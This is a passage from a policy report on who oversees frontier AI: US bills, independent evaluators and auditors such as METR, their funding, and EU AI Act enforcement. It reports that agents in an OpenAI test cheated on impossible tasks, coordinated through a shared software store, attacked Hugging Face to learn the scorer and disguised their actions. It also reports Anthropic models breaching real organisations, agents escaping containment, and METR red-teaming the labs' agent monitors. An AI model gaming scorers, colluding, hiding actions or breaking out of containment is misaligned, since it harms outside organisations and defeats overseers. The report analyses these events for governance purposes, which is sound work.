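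Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument against relying on private evaluators, but a much weaker one against the centre, whose agreements already cover classified testing. The NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks, but it also spies on foreign computer systems, so it may prefer to keep some weaknesses secret. The bill would be better if it had the centre's staff run part of each review and required a public summary of each one.

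### After the November elections

None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. A member would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support to pass them, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers.

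H.R. 9363 has the best chance of returning in a similar form. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, supported Obernolte's $100 million amendment. The Republican chairman also wanted a higher figure, and Kratsios has endorsed more resources. A mandatory review would be harder to pass because Trump's order rejects compulsory approval, although Lawler's support shows that some Republicans would accept one. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a related bill on frontier developers, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

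From January, committee chairs in the new Democratic majority will be able to subpoena the assessments that the centre stopped publishing in June, with no need for a new law. The administration might resist for months, and committees would have to keep any dangerous technical details secret. But a published summary of even a few assessments would let outsiders compare the centre's findings with the White House's decisions.

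## Independent evaluators and auditors

Private organisations also test frontier models and check developers' claims about them. These organisations have no legal power, so each developer decides whether to let them see an unreleased model. Even so, one of them, METR, investigated a serious incident inside OpenAI in summer 2026 and now has staff working in Anthropic's offices.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

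An evaluator can start with a question and test a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. An auditor checks a company's practices against stated criteria and cannot start without them. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can break into a server, while an auditor might check whether the company ran every test its own safety policy required.

*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the case for examining whole companies as well as individual models. Developers often use a powerful model internally for months before they release it, and a test just before release would miss anything that went wrong in that time.

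Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and a model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because its training taught it to game them. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking whether a company kept its promises, because the company's own policy supplies the criteria.

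METR once avoided calling itself an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as pilots without formal arrangements or commitments on access.

### METR and its money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It separated from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team.

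In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This is nearly as much as the UK institute plans to spend in a year, although the donors may pay it over several years. The donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. The UK institute also supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on loss-of-control risks.

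METR does not accept money from AI companies or payment for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept access to models and free tokens, the units by which developers meter model use.

This policy is expensive. Barnes, METR's founder, explained that assessing developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with the developers for staff. If METR had 40 employees at $250,000 each, $71 million would last seven years. At $1 million each, which is not unrealistic for these specialists, it would last less than two.

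For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In separate three-week exercises, its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents and found new vulnerabilities in both. Of all this work, these exercises come closest to reducing risk directly, provided that the companies fixed the vulnerabilities.

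METR has criticised AI companies that give it free tokens. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. Six months later, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

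### Other evaluators, and an institute for auditing

Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is scheming. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before OpenAI released it in 2024, and it has a grant from the AI Safety Fund for its work on monitors for scheming agents. Developers gave part of the Fund's money, so some of Apollo's income comes indirectly from companies whose models it may test. However, a committee decides on the grants, and no single company can cut Apollo's because it disliked a result.

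Irregular is a commercial company that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Investors put $80 million into it in 2025 and will want a return. The natural customers for its tests are the few companies that build frontier models, so losing one would matter far more to Irregular than losing a client does to an ordinary accounting firm.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works on auditing. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026, arguing that AI companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described its aim as making outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI also proposed four AI Assurance Levels, meant to show how much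 confidence an audit justifies.

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target, which would fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The target works out to about $460,000 per person per year. Donors include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain commercially if audits became normal.

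Like METR, AVERI takes free model use but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR, it accepts donations from their employees. The Decoder quoted Brundage as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and reported that he said they want more accountability. They may well want tougher audits than their employers do, but many employees of AI companies also own shares in them, so METR's rule against such donations is easier for an outsider to trust.

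### What each kind of payment does

| Source of support | Example | Effect on independence | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | Commercial testers such as Irregular | The client can hire a milder tester next time | The client chooses the question |
| Philanthropy | METR, AVERI | Donors have little commercial interest in a result, but can withdraw | The body can study what no company would commission |
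| Government contracts | METR's work for the European AI Office | The agency may prefer findings that suit its policy | The contract sets the subject |
| Free model access | METR, AVERI | The developer can stop or limit the access | The tester sees only what the developer offers |

Philanthropy gives an evaluator the most freedom, but donors' priorities influence what the evaluator studies. METR's donors care strongly about loss of control, so METR can employ dozens of people on that risk. An evaluator that wanted to test hiring software for discrimination would have to find different donors. Foundations can also change their priorities within a year or two, whereas a developer that needs every new model tested will keep returning.

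Free access to developers' unreleased models, versions without safety filters and internal records is the hardest support for METR to replace, because it could not buy such access. If every developer stopped giving away ordinary tokens, METR could buy them with donations.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an example of this work. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into software through a specified weakness. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Many had impossible tasks, because the benchmark contained weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the intended way, and these agents looked for ways to cheat.

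METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The investigation went as follows:

1. On 29 July OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself contributed.
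2. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices for two days.
3. OpenAI supplied the agents' messages and about 285 records of individual runs, which included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers over the course of the work.
4. The investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, and added a set of almost 1,200 runs that it had selected by a simple search.
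5. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages.

The three people on METR's investigation could not read some 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents involved. METR found mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled the team. A larger team would have helped, although METR thought no human team could have done a similar investigation in the same time.

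OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, what it planned to fix, or how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had previously called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

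OpenAI paid no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, nearly twice the $220,000 that Epoch AI reported for one test campaign. METR could have covered that sum from its donations. But OpenAI also raised the limit on processing speed tenfold and provided a version of the model without the filters that block hacking requests, which METR called crucial to its work.

On 26 August METR and Redwood published 91 pages, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account except the scope and terms of the engagement. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR marked.

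METR also faced a subtler pressure because it wanted to be invited again. It disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and editing. METR stood by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. Refusing fees therefore removes only some of a developer's influence.

Around this time, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, restricted researchers' access to it, and reported slowing some training to improve safety. These changes can't confidently be credited to METR, because the model was already unavailable to the investigators and their work did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. The investigation mainly produced public knowledge about how agents can cooperate against their instructions, which other developers could use to protect their own tests.

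A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law require companies to grant it after serious incidents. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both have a point, because OpenAI let outsiders in within weeks and gave them more data when they asked, but other companies can decline to do the same.

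### What a safe test requires

Hugging Face was not the only victim. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A body that tests dangerous abilities therefore needs more than good questions and computing time. It has to:

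- keep the agents away from real systems, including through shared tools that look harmless;
- check that the tasks are possible, since an impossible one gives an agent a reason to cheat;
- watch the agents during the test, with someone on duty who can stop it;
- keep records that the agents cannot alter.

In the Hugging Face case, METR estimated that more than 7% of the records it reviewed contained actions that agents had disguised, usually as small experiments, so a tester that trusted its logs completely could reach the wrong conclusion.

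An evaluator also needs to protect what developers entrust to it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for unreleased models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models, and that others later probed its public systems. It believes neither group reached sensitive information. An initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

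This work takes staff. If the hypothetical testing body with $10 million a year hired five security engineers, it could afford 11 test campaigns instead of 17. Money alone is not enough, because OpenAI can outspend any outside evaluator and still lost control of its agents. Before a cyber test, developers and testers should agree on who checks the setup and who stops the test, since each may assume the other has taken care of it.

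### When public bodies should do the audit

Governments can run audits themselves or supervise private firms that run them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches across nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

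The researchers divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. For each industry, they scored conditions that might explain who does the work, and compared the scores with how much public bodies took part. Some scores relied on rough proxies. For example, they used the number of Google News results to estimate public concern, and the invasiveness of the audit to estimate the cost of checking a company's claims.

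Public bodies took a larger part where the audit involved sensitive information, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, for example, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

Because advanced AI meets all four conditions for some tests, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that require looking inside a model or seeing confidential details of how it works. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at tests that only involve asking a model questions and reading its answers.

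One estimate is that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Employing 300 people at $250,000 each would cost $75 million a year. The American testing centre receives $10 million, and H.R. 9363 would authorise at most $20 million.

The researchers acknowledge that the study describes how nine regimes divide the work without measuring whether the regimes work well, that it cannot show that the conditions caused the division, and that the staffing figure is a first approximation. Still, the nine regimes are enough to show that modern industries do not usually leave their most dangerous products to private testers alone.

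Frontier AI has developed almost the other way round. METR, a private non-profit, has read OpenAI's raw records and seen some of Anthropic's most sensitive data, while the US government centre struggled to keep a director. Developers can more easily give a non-profit access because, like the UK institute, it cannot punish them. This arrangement suits the companies but is not necessarily right for the public.

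### Laws that create customers

Most frontier developers can decide each year whether to pay for an outside audit. A law that requires one gives auditors a steady income, which lets them hire and train people in advance. Legislators have proposed several versions:

| Measure | What it does for auditors |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Provides for yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify AI models or developers |
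| California AB 1405 | Proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Would have independent bodies verify developers' safety practices |

The three measures create demand for audits in different ways. Illinois makes audits compulsory. SB 813, in its original form, would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405 would not require anyone to buy an audit, but it would let buyers check who the auditor was and whether others had complained. Existing law requires less. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get an outside audit.

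The Hugging Face attack added to the pressure in Congress. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in the bill on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill had not become law by December.

The market would start small. If six developers each paid $1 million for a yearly audit, that would pay for about 24 people at $250,000 each. Even so, Illinois has left time before 2028, so firms that expect customers can start recruiting now. METR does not accept compensation for its assessments, so most of the fees would go to commercial firms unless METR changes its policy or works for free.

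Insurers and business customers could also create demand for audits without any law, as Brundage expects. A bank might refuse to buy an unaudited model, and an insurer might charge its developer more. This would work best for ordinary business risks such as data leaks, which insurers can price from past claims. They have no past claims for a model that escapes human control.

### Evaluators inside the companies

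In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised a similar approach. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

During the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, Reuters reported that same week. Under the final terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed. Customer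 data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits.

Anthropic plans three levels of access:

- **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator needs approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, began here by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator can publish without approval, subject to removals that it can challenge.
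- **Access like an employee's.** METR has this level, with similar rights to publish.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since people who share an office hear about problems that never reach a formal report. But Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which evaluators to admit, and experts told Reuters that this raised concerns about independence.

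Separately from the embedded work, METR was already conducting an 11-week study at Anthropic of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

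Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR was also free to publish the unwelcome conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

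Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to develop AI faster. The safety concern about rivals is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by giving the full version to the British or American testing institute, whose staff already handle confidential information about its models.

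### Choosing and paying the auditor

The main objection to private auditing is that companies pay their own auditors and can switch to another the next year if they dislike a report. This problem would be severe in frontier AI, where a handful of companies would buy almost every audit.

METR deals with this by refusing payment from developers. This has worked for one well-funded organisation, but donors are unlikely to keep paying for yearly audits of every developer, and it seems odd that charities should bear a cost that rich companies create. AVERI, like Stein and colleagues, looks towards a larger auditing profession. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public institutes and outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees, and assigning audit firms from a pool according to their expertise. Companies would still bear much of the cost but would no longer choose their auditors.

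Good evidence supports separating the two. Stein and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

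Drawing auditors at random from a pool and rechecking their work would be harder in AI. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is scheming, whereas a second inspector can simply measure the same chimney again. There are also few qualified evaluators, so the pool might contain only two or three, some with friends or former colleagues at the company. Appointment from a pool would suit security and governance audits first, because many ordinary firms know how to check access controls and records.

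State approval, as in SB 813, is a weaker remedy on its own. If developers could choose among approved certifiers, the certifiers might compete by being easy to satisfy, and the state would have to notice and withdraw approval. A register of auditors has the same weakness. Both would help more if the law also required auditors to publish their findings and fees, which would make it easier to spot a certifier that never failed anyone. The question of who chooses the auditors also applies to the external auditors in September's White House Accord.

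Even an auditor with no financial conflicts needs access to a company's systems, and none of these remedies provides it. METR's investigators got access at OpenAI only by invitation. A compulsory audit law should therefore state which records and models the auditor can see, and bar the company from ending the audit over an unfavorable report. Illinois has until 2028 to work out those details, and METR's published terms with Anthropic would be a reasonable place to start.

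## The EU AI Office and the national authorities

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives public officials a legal right to the kind of access that METR got at OpenAI only by invitation. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to act through its AI Office to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models (the versatile models behind chatbots and agents), order them to make changes and fine them. By early December the Office had sent out several rounds of questions, but the Commission had not ordered a change or fined anyone.

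### Who does what under the Act

Under the Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it also supervises AI products that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the AI that EU institutions use.

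| Body | Advises, tests or compels | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Tests and compels, for general-purpose models | EU budget |
| AI Board, with a representative from each member state | Advises and coordinates | Member states pay their representatives, and the AI Office provides the secretariat |
| Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts | Advises, and its members can help with tests | EU budget, though a state that borrows an expert may owe a fee |
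| National market surveillance authorities | Test and compel, for most other AI systems | National budgets |
| Notified bodies | Test, and can refuse a certificate | Companies that need the certificate |

The Scientific Panel has more influence than most advisers because it can formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. An alert gives the Office grounds to test the model. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the 24-country assessment described earlier.

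An Advisory Forum also brings in companies and civil society groups. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum chose its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only in mid-November, more than three months after enforcement began. Two days later, the leaders of the Panel and the Forum attended a Board meeting to discuss how the three bodies could work together. With so many advisers, they spend some of their time coordinating with one another.

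The AI Office is a department of the European Commission. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared three designs for the EU level: keeping the work inside the Commission, giving it to an arm's-length agency, or combining the two. They preferred the combination. Because the EU kept the work inside the Commission, the commissioners who would approve a fine on an American developer also negotiate trade with the United States.

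### Notified bodies

A notified body is a public or private laboratory or certification firm that a member state approves to check products against EU rules. These bodies already certify medical devices and machinery. When the AI Act's rules for these products apply, a company that puts AI into a medical scanner, for example, will have the body examine its technical documents and quality controls as well. Without a certificate, the company cannot sell the scanner in the EU.

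The Act requires notified bodies to assess only some high-risk systems. Providers of most others, including hiring software, assess their own systems, and general-purpose models do not need a certificate. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Notified bodies therefore have no track record under the Act yet.

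Companies choose and pay their notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in private auditing. The Act reduces this conflict by having a national authority approve each body and withdraw approval from any that perform badly. Certificates also expire after a few years. These safeguards are weaker than the random assignment of auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

### The AI Office's money and staff

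The €46.5 million that Araujo and colleagues recorded was for setting up the Office. According to Euronews (2024), the Commission planned to raise it by reallocating funds within the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing, and member states questioned the plan. The sum does not show what the Office can spend now, so its staff numbers are a better guide to its present capacity.

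The EU AI Office took about two years to reach its planned size. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. An opinion article in the European Business Review put the staff at around 85 in early 2025, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

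The safety unit, known as A3, supervises the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, reported 37 officials. On either count, only about a quarter of the Office's staff work on the risks for which the EU claims its strongest powers. The UK institute, which has no such powers, has more than twice as many technical staff as the unit.

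Recruitment has been slow, partly because EU pay scales compete badly with salaries in the AI industry, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. The unit has still hired some strong specialists, including people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

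*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If each person cost €200,000 a year, including pension and office space, going from 37 people to 160 would add about €25 million a year. The Commission could afford this. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, enough to pay the extra staff for 36 years.

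Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee towards the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers. Adding one would require changing the law, but it would let the Office's budget grow with the industry without depending on how many breaches it finds. Paying regulators directly from the fines they impose would be unwise, because it would give them a reason to find breaches.

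### From a request to a fine

Christoph describes how the Commission can increase the pressure on a developer of general-purpose models:

1. **Request for information.** The AI Office asks for documents, such as technical descriptions, test reports and summaries of training data.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel sends an alert, the Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model and even its source code. Before that, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its own tests and safeguards.
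3. **Corrective measure.** If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the law or add safeguards. In an extreme case it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
4. **Fine.** The Commission can impose up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

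The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes most of the leading developers. For Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion.

A developer that ignores a request or denies access appears to face a fine of up to 3% of turnover, because Article 101 of the Act puts these refusals under the same ceiling as other breaches. tportal reports this figure, but Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The difference matters because a company might accept a smaller fine to keep its records closed.

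Losing access to the market could hurt more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). However, the EU must notice a problem before it can act, because developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a government review before release.

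### Four months of requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and as a lawyer who represents developers he may have seen them arrive. There were two sets:

- Developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.
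- More than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data received questions about that data and about copyright. These companies had also stayed out of the Office's informal talks on compliance.

The Office had titled the letters "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about the AI *systems* the Office supervises does not have to answer, but it risks a fine if its reply is misleading. Requests that the Commission makes by formal decision are stricter. If the same distinction applies to *models*, the Office started with its mildest formal tool.

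In September the Commission said it was building secure environments to run its own tests of advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, the Office will have to rely more on outside experts such as METR.

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's agent escapes. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models had caused them. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are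 becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months, enforcement had reached only the first of the four steps.

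This is not slow by EU standards. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the DSA within months of gaining its powers but fined no platform during the first year. But the AI industry moves faster. METR was reading OpenAI's records within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, while the Office sent its detailed questions more than three months after the attack.

The requests have given the Office information it needs before it can do anything else. They may also have prompted fixes inside the companies, but neither the Commission nor the companies have named one. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The six months end on 2 February 2027, so proceedings opened in January would fall just inside them.

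### Tests before release

The incidents of summer 2026 raised the question of whether the Act covers escapes during testing, which more staff would not settle. The Act generally exempts research and testing that a developer does before it puts a model on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applied.

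Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of the companies' risk assessment. This argument is reasonable for a model already on sale in the EU, because its developer has to assess and reduce its systemic risks, but much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company could use. If the exemption fully covers such models, the EU's powers begin only at release, even though an agent in a San Francisco laboratory can attack a European hospital months earlier. Lawmakers could close this gap by exempting only tests that stay within the developer's own systems.

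Enforcement also faces a political obstacle. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google. The New York Times found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical repercussions (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he wanted. Three civil society groups have since asked EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market.

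Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, now co-chair of the Advisory Forum, warned against the different mistake of spending all the enforcement effort on cyberattacks and loss of control because they make headlines. The Office has fewer than 40 people working on advanced models, so it cannot easily follow both pieces of advice.

### The member states

Each of the 27 member states had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, and notifying authorities approve notified bodies. States could create a new agency, give the job to an existing regulator, or set up a centre of AI expertise inside one. Novelli and colleagues pointed out that a new agency would hire people for the task but take a long time to establish, while an existing regulator would know its industry but might consider AI only from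 that industry's perspective. They favoured a centre of expertise for Germany, perhaps inside the financial or network regulator.

EU governments chose different kinds of bodies to enforce the AI Act. Spain had already created an AI agency, AESIA. Italy gave the work to its existing agencies for digital government and cybersecurity, and Ireland divided it among more than a dozen regulators. Germany and many other states missed the deadline for naming an authority. Until a state names one, no regulator there can enforce the rules for most uses of AI, however high the maximum fine.

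Funding a national authority is harder than naming one, which takes a law or a decree. The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money and technical resources, and enough permanent staff with the right expertise, but it sets no figures for any of these. Every two years, states report on their authorities' resources to the Commission, which passes the reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations. The Act does not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot readily compare what a German and a Maltese authority can do. In theory the Commission could take a state to court for underfunding its authority, but it would struggle to prove what counts as adequate.

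Experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, suggests that member states' duty to resource their AI authorities is weak. The GDPR also obliges states to resource their regulators properly, yet critics still say some of the 27 states' regulators are too poorly funded to enforce it well. A year after the deadline for naming AI authorities, Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* still described naming and resourcing them as something member states "are expected" to do.

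Delaying the high-risk rules has given national authorities more time to recruit, but also given finance ministers a reason to postpone funding. Other duties already apply. Since August 2026, users have had to be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes have had to be labelled. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. National authorities and the AI Office enforce that ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

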